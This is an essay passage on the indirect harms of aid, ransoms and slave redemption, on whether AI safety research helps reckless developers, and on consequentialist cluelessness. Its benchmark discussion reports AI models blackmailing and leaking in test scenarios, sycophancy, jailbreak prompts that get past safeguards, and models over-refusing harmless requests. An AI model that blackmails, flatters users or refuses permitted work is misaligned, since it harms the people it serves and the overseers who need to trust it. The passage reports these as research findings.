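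Temkin also worries that gifts that each do good might together do harm. In a hypothetical case, one hundred charities each run a clinic that saves ten lives. Once all hundred are open, the health ministry decides it can close its own service, and 2,000 people die as a result. Together, the clinics have led to a net loss of 1,000 lives. Yet if the ministry wouldn't reopen its service when one clinic shut, closing any single clinic would only lead to ten more deaths.

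The conflict is less sharp for a charity that is still deciding whether to open. If it thinks there is a one in 100 chance that its clinic will tip the ministry into closing its own service, it should expect to cause $0.01 \times 2{,}000 = 20$ deaths and prevent ten. Staying out then has the higher expected value, and it is also what the charities would want as a group. But to estimate that chance, the charity needs some idea of how close the ministry is to closing its service, and it may have none.

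Temkin's worry is strongest for large transfers to governments that depend on aid, which is also where Andersen and colleagues found the most leakage. It is weaker for a small charity that hands out bednets, because the nets bring the government little money and are hard to use to gain power. Temkin shows that such harms sometimes occur. To show that a particular gift does more harm than good, he would also need to estimate how much that gift adds to them.

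The political scientist Emily Clough (2015) makes the second criticism in an essay on effective altruism, the movement that tries to find the most cost-effective ways of doing good. She is concerned about charities that provide services the state also provides. Suppose a charity opens a school that is better than the local state school. The families who move their children are likely to be the better-informed and more determined ones, who also used to complain when teachers didn't turn up. Without them, the state school may get worse for the children who stay.

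Clough argues that randomised trials, which effective altruists rely on heavily, can miss this harm because they measure the effect on people who receive the service. A trial can also count the harm as a benefit. Suppose pupils at both schools would have scored 50 without the charity, but pupils at the charity's school now score 60 and those at the state school average 45. A trial comparing the two schools would show a gain of 15 points, but the real gain is 10. The other five points are the harm to pupils at the state school.

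How much this matters depends on whether the state was already responding to complaints. If officials had always ignored parents, the state school loses little when the most vocal ones leave. The argument is also weaker against a charity that works through government clinics, since such a charity gives nobody a reason to leave them. Researchers could test Clough's claim by comparing state schools in towns where the charity opened a school with those in towns where it didn't. That would detect the damage within a few years, but not a slower change in what citizens expect of their government.

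### Ransoms

A ransom gives kidnappers money and evidence that kidnapping pays. That evidence would remain even if the police recovered all the money the next day, and other groups can learn from it without receiving anything.

Brandt, George and Sandler (2016) tried to measure how terrorist kidnappers respond to concessions. They grouped countries by how often those countries gave in, and studied how the number of kidnappings changed after kidnappers negotiated successfully. More success was followed by more kidnappings, and the researchers concluded that governments shouldn't make concessions.

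Their result is what most people would expect, but its direction is easier to believe than its size, because nobody assigns ransoms at random. A well-organised group that is good at holding hostages is more likely to get what it demands, and it would probably go on to kidnap more people whether or not anyone paid. Governments may also give in more readily when kidnappings are already increasing. Either pattern would make concessions look more harmful than they are.

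The number of further kidnappings a ransom causes matters a great deal to the family or employer deciding whether to pay it. Suppose that a hostage has a 40% chance of being killed if nobody pays and none if somebody does, and that one in ten people kidnapped later will die. Paying would then prevent as many deaths as it causes, on average, if it led to four more kidnappings. The family or employer can't learn from a study that finds only "more kidnappings" whether one more payment leads to four or to a small fraction of one.

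### Buying slaves' freedom

Economists can say more about payments that free slaves, because slaves have a market price. Redemption, the practice of buying enslaved people in order to free them, was controversial in America before the Civil War and is again today. *Buying Freedom*, edited by Appiah and Bunzl, collects discussions of it by economists, historians and philosophers. The redeemers' money may encourage traders to capture more people, and a chapter by Dean Karlan and Alan Krueger analyzes this risk with an ordinary supply and demand diagram.

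The result depends on two elasticities. The elasticity of supply, $e_S$, is the percentage by which traders increase the number of people they sell when the price rises by 1%. The elasticity of demand, $e_D$, is the percentage by which slave owners reduce their purchases when the price rises by the same amount.

Suppose traders sell $Q$ people a year before the redeemers arrive. The redeemers then buy $R$ people, and their extra demand pushes up the price by some fraction $x$. Traders respond by selling about $e_S x Q$ more people, and owners respond by buying about $e_D x Q$ fewer. Everyone the redeemers buy must come from one of these two changes, so

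$$R = e_S x Q + e_D x Q, \qquad \text{which gives} \qquad x = \frac{R}{Q(e_S + e_D)}.$$

Putting this value of $x$ back into $e_S x Q$ gives the number of people captured because of the redemption:

$$\text{new captures} = R \times \frac{e_S}{e_S + e_D}.$$

The number of people held as slaves falls by the rest of $R$. With $e_S = 3$, $e_D = 1$ and $R = 100$, 75 more people are captured and 25 fewer are held. If the market began with 1,000 sales a year, a price rise of 2.5% is enough to produce these changes.

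Macmillan's *Slave Redemption When the Supply Curve Is Not Perfectly Inelastic*, a textbook example with invented numbers, has the same ratio on a larger scale. Before the redeemers arrive, owners buy 1,000 slaves at $15 each. The redeemers drive the price up to $30. At that price owners buy only 600, but traders supply 2,200. The redeemers free 1,600 people, of whom 1,200 would never have been enslaved without them, so 400 fewer people remain in slavery than if the redeemers had not come.

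The redeemers in this example spend $48,000 buying slaves at $30 each, which works out to $120 for each one-person reduction in the number of people enslaved. The traders' revenue rises from $15,000 to $66,000.

At the other extreme, traders can't capture more people, however high the price goes. Macmillan's *Slave Redemption Works Best When the Supply Curve for Slaves Is Perfectly Inelastic* describes this case. Redeemers push the price from $15 to $50 and buy 800 people. Owners cut their purchases from 1,000 to 200, so 800 fewer people are enslaved.

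The fraction in the formula can't be more than one, however strongly traders respond, so freeing 100 people leads to at most 100 new captures. In this model, then, redemption can't increase the number of people held as slaves.

It isn't a complete answer, because being captured is a terrible thing even for someone who is soon freed. In the case with 100 people redeemed, 25 fewer people live in slavery but 75 more go through a raid and a period of captivity. Let $c$ be the harm of being captured and held until sale, and $h$ the further harm of remaining a slave. Redemption does more good than harm when $25h$ is greater than $75c$, so capture must be less than a third as bad as what follows. In general the condition is

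$$\frac{c}{h} < \frac{e_D}{e_S}.$$

| Supply elasticity | Demand elasticity | New captures per 100 redeemed | Fewer people held | Redemption does net good if |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 100 | always |
| 1 | 1 | 50 | 50 | $c < h$ |
| 3 | 1 | 75 | 25 | $c < h/3$ |
| 9 | 1 | 90 | 10 | $c < h/9$ |

If raiders kill people while capturing others, those deaths count toward $c$ and could make it larger than $h$. Redemption would then do harm even if the two elasticities were equal.

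A steady price doesn't prove that a redemption programme is causing no raids, so redeemers can't safely rely on watching the price and stopping if it rises. In *Slave Redemption When it Takes Time to Redeem Slaves*, Carol Ann Rogers and Kenneth Swinnerton drop the assumption that buyers and sellers find each other immediately. In their model, a redemption programme doesn't necessarily raise the price, and it can increase the number of people captured even while slowing the flow of people into actual slavery.

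The limit of one new capture for each person freed doesn't apply to ransoms, because it depends on slave owners buying fewer people when the price rises. Kidnappers who live off ransoms have no other customers to lose when the price rises. A single large ransom may also raise what every kidnapper in the region expects to earn, which could lead to several more kidnappings.

Even for slavery, the formula treats the traders' abilities as fixed. Traders whose revenue has more than quadrupled can buy vehicles and guns, which would let them capture more people at any given price, including after the redeemers have gone home. But people who return to their villages may warn others how the raiders work, which would make captures harder. Neither change appears in the two elasticities, and even those would be hard to estimate because slave traders are unlikely to publish sales data.

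## Safety research that also helps reckless developers

A relief agency can try to keep its food away from an armed group, but researchers who publish a safety technique cannot control who uses it. They may even want a reckless developer to use it, because that developer's system is the most dangerous one. But the developer may respond by building something more powerful, or the technique may turn out to make AI more capable in general. It may also be that only careful developers adopt the technique, and fall behind as a result.

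### How competition can use up a safety gain

Drivers who wear seatbelts may drive a little faster and so lose some of the protection. Taking more risk because an activity has become safer is called risk compensation. With seatbelts and bicycle helmets, it usually cancels only part of the benefit, according to Modeling Cooperation, a group that has built a tool for exploring AI competition. AI companies have an extra reason to take more risk, because their rivals may overtake them if they don't.

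The model behind that tool comes from *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App* (Trager, Bova and colleagues, 2022). In the model, a developer that accepts a higher risk of disaster can expect a more capable system, as long as no disaster happens. A safety breakthrough lowers the risk at any given level of performance. The developer can then keep performance the same and have less risk, or raise performance until the risk returns to its original level.

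A hypothetical developer has a system with a performance of 1 and a 0.2 chance of disaster for each unit of performance. A breakthrough halves the risk per unit to 0.1. If the developer then doubles performance to 2, the total risk is $2 \times 0.1 = 0.2$, the same as before. If it can only reach 1.5, the risk falls to 0.15, which is half the reduction it would get by keeping performance at 1.

It may seem odd that a developer would double its performance exactly, but a simple payoff can produce this. Write $p$ for performance and $c$ for the risk per unit, and suppose the developer earns $p^{1/4}$ if there is no disaster and nothing if there is one. It then chooses $p$ to maximise

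$$p^{1/4}(1 - cp),$$

which is highest when $cp = 1/5$. The developer accepts a risk of 0.2 whatever $c$ is, and turns every safety gain into performance. If competition makes its earnings depend more steeply on performance, say as $p^{1/2}$, it accepts a risk of one third instead, and a safety gain still doesn't lower it. The extra performance may be worth something to the developer's customers, but nobody is any safer.

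The breakthrough still reduces risk if the developer is already at the limit of performance, where going further would be impossibly expensive. If that limit is 1, the breakthrough cuts the risk from 0.2 to 0.1. If the limit is 1.5, the developer offsets small breakthroughs by raising performance, so the total risk stays at 0.2 until the risk per unit of performance falls to about 0.13. Only improvements beyond that point reduce the total risk.

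A developer that cares little about safety is probably at the limit already, so a safety technique will reduce its risk. A fairly careful developer has held back some performance, and the technique gives it a reason to stop. As Modeling Cooperation points out, safety improvements may therefore be most useful when companies are not safety-conscious. This result assumes that the limit is fixed. If safer systems encourage researchers to find ways past it, some risk compensation returns.

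For total risk to rise in the example, performance would have to more than double. In the model of Trager and colleagues, total risk can rise only if the safety improvement works at every level of performance and a particular formula determines who wins the competition. Modeling Cooperation considers both assumptions quite restrictive and the result highly unlikely in practice. The model gives more reason to fear that a safety technique will achieve nothing than that it will do net harm. It is only a model, though, and doesn't measure how strongly real AI companies respond.

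### Leaders and laggards

In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a preliminary draft, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) found that a safety improvement could backfire more easily. They modelled two states racing to deploy a risky technology, such as a military use of AI. Each state's knowledge can rise from level 1 to level 3. In each period, a state can wait, deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, or deploy a weaker one it understands better. The most powerful version gives it the best chance of winning but also the highest chance of a disaster that harms both states. At level 3, a state has mastered the technology and can't cause a disaster.

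A disaster gives both states a payoff of −1. Otherwise the winner gets 0 and the loser gets $-e$, where $e$ is the enmity between them and lies between 0 and 1. Losing is better than a disaster, but only slightly when enmity is high.

In one of their examples, enmity is 0.3 and one state starts ahead. If the most powerful version carries less than about a 17% chance of disaster per attempt, both states deploy it whether they are leading, lagging or level. Between about 17% and 20%, they deploy it only if the laggard catches up. Above about 20%, neither deploys it before mastering the technology. Research that cut the risk from 21% to 19% could therefore lead states to deploy a version they would otherwise have left alone. A large enough cut would still make the race safer, because once both states deploy the most powerful version at every stage, further cuts can't lead them to choose a riskier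 one.

The exact percentages depend on numbers chosen for illustration, but the reason for the jumps is more general. It also explains why safety research is more likely to reduce risk between bitter enemies than between mild rivals. Bitter enemies would use the dangerous version anyway, so making it safer reduces the risk. Mild rivals might have held back, and a safer version could lead them to use it. This is no reason to welcome enmity, which never reduces the risk in this model.

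Research can also help a laggard catch up, which can make the race more or less dangerous depending on how hostile the rivals are and how far behind the laggard is. If enmity is moderate, or the laggard is too far behind to have much chance of winning, it waits, and helping it catch up makes the race more dangerous. But a laggard that hates its rival and is only a little behind may cut corners because that is its only chance of winning. Catching up lets it be more careful, which lowers the shared risk. Someone deciding whether to share a technique with a lagging state would need to know which case applies.

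### Helping only the careful developer

An obvious solution is to help only developers who take safety seriously. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) studies a version of this in which someone makes computing power cheaper for particular developers. The developers divide their computing power between performance, which helps them win, and safety, which makes a disaster less likely.

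It helps to begin with what happens when everyone gets more computing power. Let $X_s$ and $X_p$ be the amounts that a developer spends on safety and on performance. Its performance $p$ and its safety $s$, measured as the odds that it causes no disaster, are

$$p = B X_p^{\beta}, \qquad s = A X_s^{\alpha} p^{-\theta}.$$

Here $A$ and $B$ are constants, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ measure how effectively spending increases safety and performance, respectively, and $\theta$ measures how much harder a powerful system is to make safe. Multiplying both kinds of spending by $m$ multiplies safety by $m^{\alpha - \theta\beta}$. Suppose $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are both 0.5 and the odds against a disaster are 4 to 1, a risk of 20%. Doubling all spending raises the risk to about 26% if $\theta = 2$, but lowers it to about 17% if $\theta = 0.5$. When identical developers compete, cheaper computing power makes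 them safer only if $\theta$ is below $\alpha/\beta$.

When the help goes to one developer, a large enough subsidy can make the chance of disaster as small as we like, because its rivals can no longer compete and it can spend heavily on safety. A smaller subsidy can increase the risk, because its rivals are still competing. Jensen and colleagues found that subsidising a developer that is much more safety-conscious than its rivals usually reduces risk, while subsidising one that is only somewhat more safety-conscious often increases it. They count a developer as safety-conscious if it believes safety is expensive to achieve, and the result is less reliable under other definitions.

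In practice, a government would have to judge whether a company is much more careful than its rivals or only somewhat so, presumably from what the company says and does. A published technique is also harder to target than a discount on computing power, since anyone can read it.

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, modelled firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or exceed humans across a wide range of cognitive tasks. Each firm divides limited resources between speed and safety. In the model, splitting the same resources among more firms increases both the total devoted to speed and the risk of catastrophe if AGI arrives.

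When the number of firms exceeds a critical number, they keep racing even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them. Dziuda, quoted by UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the three economists work, explains that a catastrophe would affect a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win. Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. It can also lower the risk of catastrophe when there are few firms, because they spend some of the resources on safety, but above the same critical number it raises the risk.

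These papers help identify what the sign of an indirect effect could depend on, but they are much less useful for estimating the effect of a particular safety technique. Jensen and colleagues could base their performance formula on a fair amount of data about how AI systems improve with computing power, but they acknowledge that far less research exists on how safety improves with it. It is even harder to measure how hostile two states are or how careful a company is.

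### Does safer also mean more capable?

A reckless developer gains more from a safety technique that also makes its systems more capable overall. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) looked for this overlap in benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing AI models. They took the scores of 26 chat models on twelve tests of general ability and calculated the weighted combination of these scores that varied most between models. They used this combination, which captured about 71% of the variation, as each model's capability score. They then checked whether models with higher capability scores also ranked higher on safety benchmarks. A correlation of 1 means that the two rankings are the same, 0 that they are unrelated, and −1 that one is the reverse of the other.

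Many of the safety benchmarks mostly tracked capability. The correlation was 0.82 for ETHICS, which tests whether a model can recognise moral considerations, and 0.81 for TruthfulQA, which tests whether it repeats common misconceptions. Companies could therefore present an ordinary improvement in capability as progress on safety, which the paper calls safetywashing. But more capable models did worse on a test of sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear. The choice of metric could matter as much as the subject. Ren and colleagues tried two measures of whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy, and their correlations with capability were 0.96 and 0.20.

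The models in that study are now old, and later results are mixed. *PropensityBench* (2025) tests how prone models are to dangerous behaviour in areas such as cybersecurity. It found a correlation of only about 0.10 between safety and a model's rating on LMArena, where people vote for the better of two answers. Ren and colleagues had found that an earlier version of this rating, which they studied as a measure of alignment, largely tracked capability. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested models released in 2024 and 2025, and measured capability with exam-style knowledge tests.

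The studies measured capability in different ways, so the figures below aren't strictly comparable. In every row, a positive number means that more capable models were safer.

| Test | What a model must do to score well | Correlation with capability | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognise moral considerations | 0.82 | Ren and colleagues |
| TruthfulQA | Avoid common misconceptions | 0.81 | Ren and colleagues |
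| R-Judge (balanced accuracy) | Tell safe from unsafe behaviour in records of AI agents | 0.71 | Wang and colleagues |
| Jailbreak prompts | Refuse harmful requests that use tricks to get past safeguards | 0.08 (21 models), 0.34 (41 models) | Wang and colleagues |
| PropensityBench | Avoid dangerous behaviour | 0.10 | *PropensityBench* |
| Blackmail and leaking | Avoid both in fictional scenarios | −0.44 (21 models), −0.16 (40 models) | Wang and colleagues |
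| Sycophancy | Avoid echoing the user's opinion | −0.67 | Ren and colleagues |

Scores on tests of knowledge or recognition tend to track a model's capability, but scores on most behavioural tests don't. This makes sense, since a capable model can identify blackmail as wrong and still commit it. But the behavioural figures are unstable. Two changed a good deal when Wang and colleagues added more models, and they treat all their analyses as exploratory.

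Safety may consist of several traits that overlap with capability to different degrees. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) collected responses from up to 192 models on eight safety benchmarks and looked for traits that would explain the scores. One trait explained 47% of the variation in the models' safety, and three explained 77%: how strictly a model refuses requests, how truthful it is, and how it handles harm that depends on context. Strictness and truthfulness were almost unrelated. If truthfulness tests still correlate with capability, as they did in 2024, strictness probably doesn't correlate with it much.

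All of these correlations compare different models. They show whether capable models tend to score well on safety, but not whether a particular safety technique makes a model more capable, which the argument about reckless developers depends on. A company that adds a filter to block questions about nerve agents may raise its model's safety score without making the model better at mathematics, even if safety and capability scores are closely correlated across the industry. A better test would be to apply the technique to one model and measure its capabilities before and after.

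Even a safety technique that doesn't make a model more capable can help a reckless developer by making its product easier to sell, since the developer can spend the revenue on a larger model.

### When only careful developers adopt the technique

Other safety techniques make a product less attractive. In data from Fonseca Rivera and colleagues, models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones. A developer that cares mainly about winning customers may decide not to use such techniques.

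Some advocates of regulation see a serious problem with doing technical safety research on its own, because each new safeguard slows down the careful developers who adopt it and lets reckless ones who ignore it pull ahead. They argue that the lead then grows, as better models attract more investment and help their developers build the next ones.

For example, suppose a careful developer would cause a catastrophe with probability 2% if it led the race, and a reckless one with probability 10%. They have equal chances of leading, so the overall risk is 6%. A new safeguard halves the careful developer's risk to 1%, but it also slows the developer down, so its chance of leading falls to 40%. The overall risk is now

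$$0.4 \times 1\% + 0.6 \times 10\% = 6.4\%.$$

The safeguard works as intended, but the overall risk rises slightly. The risk would have fallen if the careful developer's chance of leading had stayed above about 44%.

This example assumes that the safeguard puts its user at a disadvantage and that the careful developer adopts it anyway. A developer that understood the race could decline a safeguard that would make it lose the lead, or use it only on its most dangerous systems. Regulators could also remove the disadvantage by requiring everyone to adopt the safeguard. The objection is hard to combine with the worry about risk compensation, because a reckless developer that ignores a technique can't use it to justify building something more powerful. Both problems can affect safety research as a whole, since some techniques are profitable to adopt and others are a disadvantage, but a critic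 of a particular technique has to decide which kind it is.

A different objection applies to techniques that a reckless developer does adopt. A company that builds a dangerous system bears only part of the harm it causes, so it will accept more risk than society should. Suppose it will release a system only if the chance of catastrophe is below 5%, while a fair weighing of everyone's interests would require less than 0.1%. Its new system has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, so the company holds it back. Then a safety technique reduces the chance to 4%, and the company releases the system. The technique has made the system safer, but it has raised the risk that the public faces from that system from zero to 4%.

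The company might have released the system anyway, perhaps because it underestimated the risk or because a rival was about to release something similar. If there was a 30% chance of that, the public faced a risk of $0.3 \times 10\% = 3\%$ without the technique, which is still lower than the 4% risk with it. If the chance was above 40%, the technique reduces the risk. A technique that brought the system's risk below 0.1% would avoid the problem. So the most worrying techniques fix enough to make a system saleable but leave the worst failures in place. They may also remove the small, visible accidents that would have warned the developer about the large one.

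### How much does safety research speed up AI?

The arguments about risk compensation and races rest on theoretical models, and those about overlap rest partly on benchmark data. Nobody can observe how the last ten years of AI would have gone without safety researchers, so whether they bring dangerous AI noticeably closer is mostly a matter of judgement.

Paul Christiano thinks safety research speeds up AI development only slightly. He helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce answers that people rate highly. Critics often cite RLHF as safety research that made AI much more useful. In a passage that *Don’t accelerate problems you’re trying to solve* quotes and disputes, Christiano replies that a simpler method, training models to imitate good answers, works nearly as well. He adds that others would increasingly have developed RLHF anyway,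 and that one should expect incidental progress from safety research to be "a small part of total progress". He roughly guesses that if a tenth of AI researchers worked on safety without worrying about this side effect, they would speed up the field by less than 1%.

He also thinks that avoiding the side effect would sacrifice a lot of safety for a short delay. Researchers would have to refuse to work on many of the most realistic approaches to safety, which make AI more useful because unreliable systems are both dangerous and hard to sell.

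*Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* objects to the replacement argument that pushing AI forward matters little if others would soon do the same work. If another team would have found a technique a year later, publishing it now still gives every developer access to it a year earlier. But the whole field advances by less than a year, because its pace depends mostly on computing power, investment and other research.

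ChatGPT is the critics' most vivid example. OpenAI's safety researchers had used RLHF to make models follow instructions, which arguably led to ChatGPT being released earlier. Google then competed harder, and investors put billions of dollars into AI. Christiano's side can answer that the excitement came mainly from OpenAI's decision to offer ChatGPT free to the public. Anthropic had trained a similar system earlier and used it for research without attracting much attention. Both accounts are plausible, but they depend on what would have happened if OpenAI had acted differently, which no one can observe.

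We can still work out how much the disagreement matters. Suppose dangerous AI is five years away, and each extra year of preparation would lower the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point. If safety researchers speed up the field by 1%, dangerous AI arrives about 18 days sooner, which raises the chance of catastrophe by about 0.05 percentage points. Their work is worthwhile if it lowers the chance by more than that, which seems a low threshold for the combined work of a tenth of the field. If they speed up the field by 20%, dangerous AI arrives ten months sooner and the threshold rises to about 0.8 points. Safety research could still exceed that, but by a much smaller margin. If each year of preparation lowers the chance of catastrophe by five points instead of one, both thresholds are five times as high.

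Even if safety projects speed up AI very little on average, a particular project may speed it up a lot. Suppose that 99 safety projects out of 100 don't affect the pace of AI, and one brings dangerous AI forward by six months. The average is less than two days per project. But a researcher with good reason to think that hers is the unusual one should use six months in her calculation. On the lower estimate of what a year is worth, her project would have to cut the chance of catastrophe by half a percentage point to make up for this, which few single projects could be expected to do. The unusual projects may also be among the most valuable for safety, because a technique that fixes a real fault in today's systems tends to make those systems more useful as well. Choosing work that helps protection more than it helps dangerous capabilities, known as differential technology development, therefore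 requires estimating both effects for each project.

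## Ignorance that cancels out and ignorance that does not

A researcher who estimated both effects of her safety project over, say, the next twenty years would still leave out most of its consequences, because her work will keep making a difference for as long as there are people. Lenman's objection to consequentialism starts from the claim that nearly everything anyone does has effects that last this long.

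### Lenman's argument

The argument depends on how easily actions change who exists. Killing someone or having a child obviously does so, and each person's existence or absence affects other people, who then have children of their own. MIT's *Notes on Lenman, "Consequentialism and Cluelessness"* (2009), a handout for an ethics class, calls the result "massive and inscrutable causal ramification". Many actions that look trivial contribute to actions like these, so their effects spread in the same way. The effects we can foresee are a tiny fraction of the total.

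In *The Cluelessness Objection*, Chappell (2023) adapts one of Lenman's examples and imagines a doctor who, many centuries ago, saved the life of a pregnant woman who turned out to be an ancestor of Hitler. Chappell reconstructs Lenman's argument from three premises: we have no idea what the long-term effects of our actions will be; if consequentialism is true, those effects determine what we ought to do; and an adequate moral theory must be able to guide action. Together, these imply that consequentialism is not an adequate theory.

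Chappell rejects the claim that an adequate theory must always offer guidance. If the fate of the world depended on whether you pulled a lever left or right, and you couldn't find out which way to pull it, you would be in a bad position, but that wouldn't mean the fate of the world didn't matter. This is a good defence of consequentialism as a theory, but it doesn't help an agency decide whether to send a convoy, because the agency still needs to know whether the remote effects leave it any reason to go.

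### Why remote effects don't fade or cancel

In *Cluelessness*, Greaves argues that it is implausible to answer Lenman by treating remote effects as too small to matter, like Smart's ripples on a pond, even when the act is very minor. Suppose she helps an old lady across the road on her way home. This slightly changes where both of them are at each moment for the rest of the day, so they delay other people by a few seconds, and those people delay others. Some of the people affected will conceive a child that day, and a few seconds' difference is very likely to change which sperm fertilises the egg, so a different child is born. Everything this child does that the other would not have done is then partly an effect of helping the old lady. Those differences matter far more than one safe crossing, and the number of people whose identity depends on the act grows with each generation.

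Another possible answer is that the remote effects are large but cancel out, because there are so many good and bad ones. The mathematics of random walks shows why this is wrong. Suppose an act has $n$ remote effects, each of which makes the world one unit better or one unit worse with equal probability, independently of the others. If $S_n$ is their sum, then for large $n$ its expected distance from zero is about

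$$E|S_n| \approx \sqrt{\frac{2n}{\pi}}.$$

With 10,000 effects, the expected distance is about 80 units. With 40,000, it is about 160. The effects mostly cancel, since 80 is less than 1% of 10,000. But the total still tends to grow with the number of effects, and we have to compare that total with the direct effect. If the direct effect is one unit of good and there are 10,000 remote effects, the chance that the act turns out better overall is only about 50.4%.

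Greaves accepts this conclusion. She thinks we can never be much more than 50% confident that one act will actually have better consequences than another.

### Why they can still cancel in expectation

The remote effects are usually far from zero, but they are as likely to be good as bad, so their average is zero. The expected value of the act in the example is therefore one unit, the same as it would be without remote effects.

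Greaves makes the same point without assuming that effects come in equal steps. Let $E_1$ be a future in which a murderous dictator takes power in the 22nd century, and $E_2$ one in which he doesn't. Perhaps helping the old lady leads to $E_1$ and walking on leads to $E_2$. Perhaps it is the other way round. If each possibility has the same probability $p$, they contribute

$$p\,[V(E_1) - V(E_2)] + p\,[V(E_2) - V(E_1)] = 0$$

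to the difference in expected value between helping and walking on. If this holds for every unforeseeable effect, only the foreseeable ones affect the comparison. This is simple cluelessness, and Greaves thinks it is harmless.

Lenman thought that a foreseeable benefit would still be a very weak reason to act, since it is a drop in the ocean. Chappell replies that the strength of the reason depends on the size of the drop, so saving a child is worth one child's life however much else is at stake. Lenman also objected that this approach treats knowing that an act makes no difference like having no idea whether it will be wonderful or terrible. Chappell agrees that these situations are very different, but thinks the difference should affect how anxious we feel and how much we want more information, and needn't affect which act we choose.

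### The principle of indifference

Lenman's other main objection is to the assumption that the two possibilities are equally likely. The usual justification is the principle of indifference, which requires us to give mutually exclusive possibilities equal probabilities if we have no more reason to believe one than another. This seems right for a coin if all we know is that it has two sides.

As a general rule, though, it leads to contradictions. Suppose someone is about to take a book from a shelf, and you know only that each cover has a single colour. You have no evidence about which colour the book will be. If you divide the possibilities into red and not red, the rule gives red a probability of 1/2. If you divide them into red, green, blue, yellow and any other colour, it gives red a probability of 1/5. The clinic's harm rate raised the same difficulty, because two ways of spreading the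 probability evenly gave opposite answers.

Greaves thinks the many philosophers who have concluded that we should abandon the principle go too far. The book example shows only that the unrestricted principle is false, and some restricted version could still be true. Medical researchers, for instance, commonly start with a "flat" prior, which spreads probability evenly before the results come in. Anyone who rejected all such reasoning would have no grounds for accepting a doctor's estimate that a treatment is likely to work.

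Greaves admits that nobody has found the right restriction for most cases, but she thinks the old lady's case clearly falls within it, because every story in which helping leads to a dictator has an exact counterpart in which walking on does. The books are a problem because we have to choose how to divide up the colours. In the old lady's case, we get the second story simply by swapping the two acts in the first, so there is much less room for a different choice to change the answer.

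Chappell replies, without using the principle, that if we know nothing about the remote effects, they give us no reason for or against helping, so nothing counts against the benefit we can see. The sceptic then has to explain why we should revise our view that saving a child has an expected value of one life saved. For someone helping an old lady, this reply leads to the same conclusion as Greaves's argument.

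### Reasons on both sides

Statistics offers another reassurance. In *Clues for consequentialists*, Burch-Brown argues that we can know that certain patterns of action tend to have better consequences, even though we don't know most effects of each act. The random walk can illustrate this. Suppose a million people each do something with a direct benefit of one unit and 10,000 random remote effects. The direct benefits total a million units. The remote effects typically total about 80,000 units in one direction or the other, so the acts together almost certainly do good.

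This only works if the remote effects have no consistent tendency. If each act also does two units of harm by some route that nobody has counted, a million acts do two million units of harm, and repeating the act makes matters worse. Complex cluelessness arises when we have reasons to suspect such a tendency but can't tell which way it goes. Greaves gives three conditions for it in *Cluelessness*. For two acts, $A_1$ and $A_2$:

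1. We have some reasons to think that the unforeseeable consequences of $A_1$ would systematically tend to be substantially better than those of $A_2$.
2. We have some reasons to think that the unforeseeable consequences of $A_2$ would systematically tend to be substantially better than those of $A_1$.
3. It is unclear how to weigh these reasons against one another.

"Unforeseeable" has a special meaning here. Greaves counts an effect as foreseeable if we have clear overall reason to think it more likely after one act than after the other, even if it is very unlikely after both.

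Greaves's main example is a donation to the Against Malaria Foundation, which distributes bednets. In slides for a talk on the subject, she assumes that $3,000 saves the life of one child under five. If the child lives another 60 years, that is about $50 for each year of healthy life. But saving the child also affects the size of the population. The child adds one person for those 60 years and may later have children, though parents may choose to have fewer children when fewer die young. Population growth could be bad because the world is overpopulated or good because it is underpopulated, and there are serious arguments for both views. Greaves also lists possible effects on political involvement and on wealth, which could in turn affect the risk of human extinction. She thinks these effects together are almost certainly larger than the 60 years gained by the child, but that we don't know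 whether they are good or bad.

A little algebra shows why their size matters. Suppose the further effects are worth either $M$ healthy years or $-M$, and the probability that they are good is $q$. The expected value of the donation is

$$60 + (2q - 1)M,$$

which is positive when $q > \tfrac{1}{2} - 30/M$. If $M$ is 100, the donation is worthwhile as long as $q$ is above 20%. If $M$ is 10,000, $q$ has to be above 49.7%. A donor who thinks that $q$ is 51% then expects a gain of 260 healthy years, while one who thinks it is 49% expects a loss of 140. Hardly anyone could defend one of these figures against the other.

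If $q$ were exactly 50%, the donation would be worthwhile however large $M$ was. But we can't use the principle of indifference to get that figure here, because the arguments that the world is overpopulated and the arguments that it is underpopulated aren't symmetric. Greaves points out that no plausible principle requires us to think a claim 50% likely just because the arguments about it are inconclusive.

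Chappell's reply is also weaker here, because the possible harms are no longer invisible. He acknowledges that it is less obvious we can ignore an effect when we are confident it is systematic and unsure only of its direction. He still thinks it is reasonable to keep the initial judgement that saving a child is good until someone offers a better one. He also thinks a small donor with little chance of resolving the question will often do best to ignore it. An organisation that directs billions of dollars has more reason to investigate.

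### The case of a harmful actor

An agency that pays al-Shabaab's toll faces both kinds of ignorance. Its lorries will delay other traffic and so change which children are born. The agency has no reason to think that the children born if the convoy goes will be better or worse than those born if it stays, so these effects cancel in expectation.

The toll is different because its possible harm has no exact counterpart if the convoy stays. If the convoy goes, al-Shabaab may spend the toll money on fighters. Holding the convoy back could also strengthen the group, since hungry young men might join for the pay, or the group might win support by handing out its own relief. But those effects depend on recruitment and local politics, while the toll's effect depends on the group's finances and what its commanders want to buy, so there is no reason to expect their probabilities or sizes to match.

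The same is true of a safety technique that a reckless developer could use. If researchers publish it, the developer's current system may become less likely to cause a disaster, but may also sell better and pay for a more dangerous successor. If they keep it secret, neither happens. The developer may still become more dangerous, perhaps because it releases its system without the fix, but not because secrecy increased its sales and paid for a successor.

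So when help also reaches a harmful actor, there are usually specific reasons on both sides. Such a case is complex if it is also unclear how to weigh those reasons, but often it is clear. In the invented convoy example, we knew the odds that the toll would pay for an attack, so we could simply calculate the expected value. The clinic's staff had only a range for the harm rate. But if the armed group would have raised 95% of the money anyway, the clinic did more good than harm across that whole range, and the case is merely uncertain. As long as their bounds are sound and they have left out nothing large, the staff know that the clinic does good on balance, though not how much.

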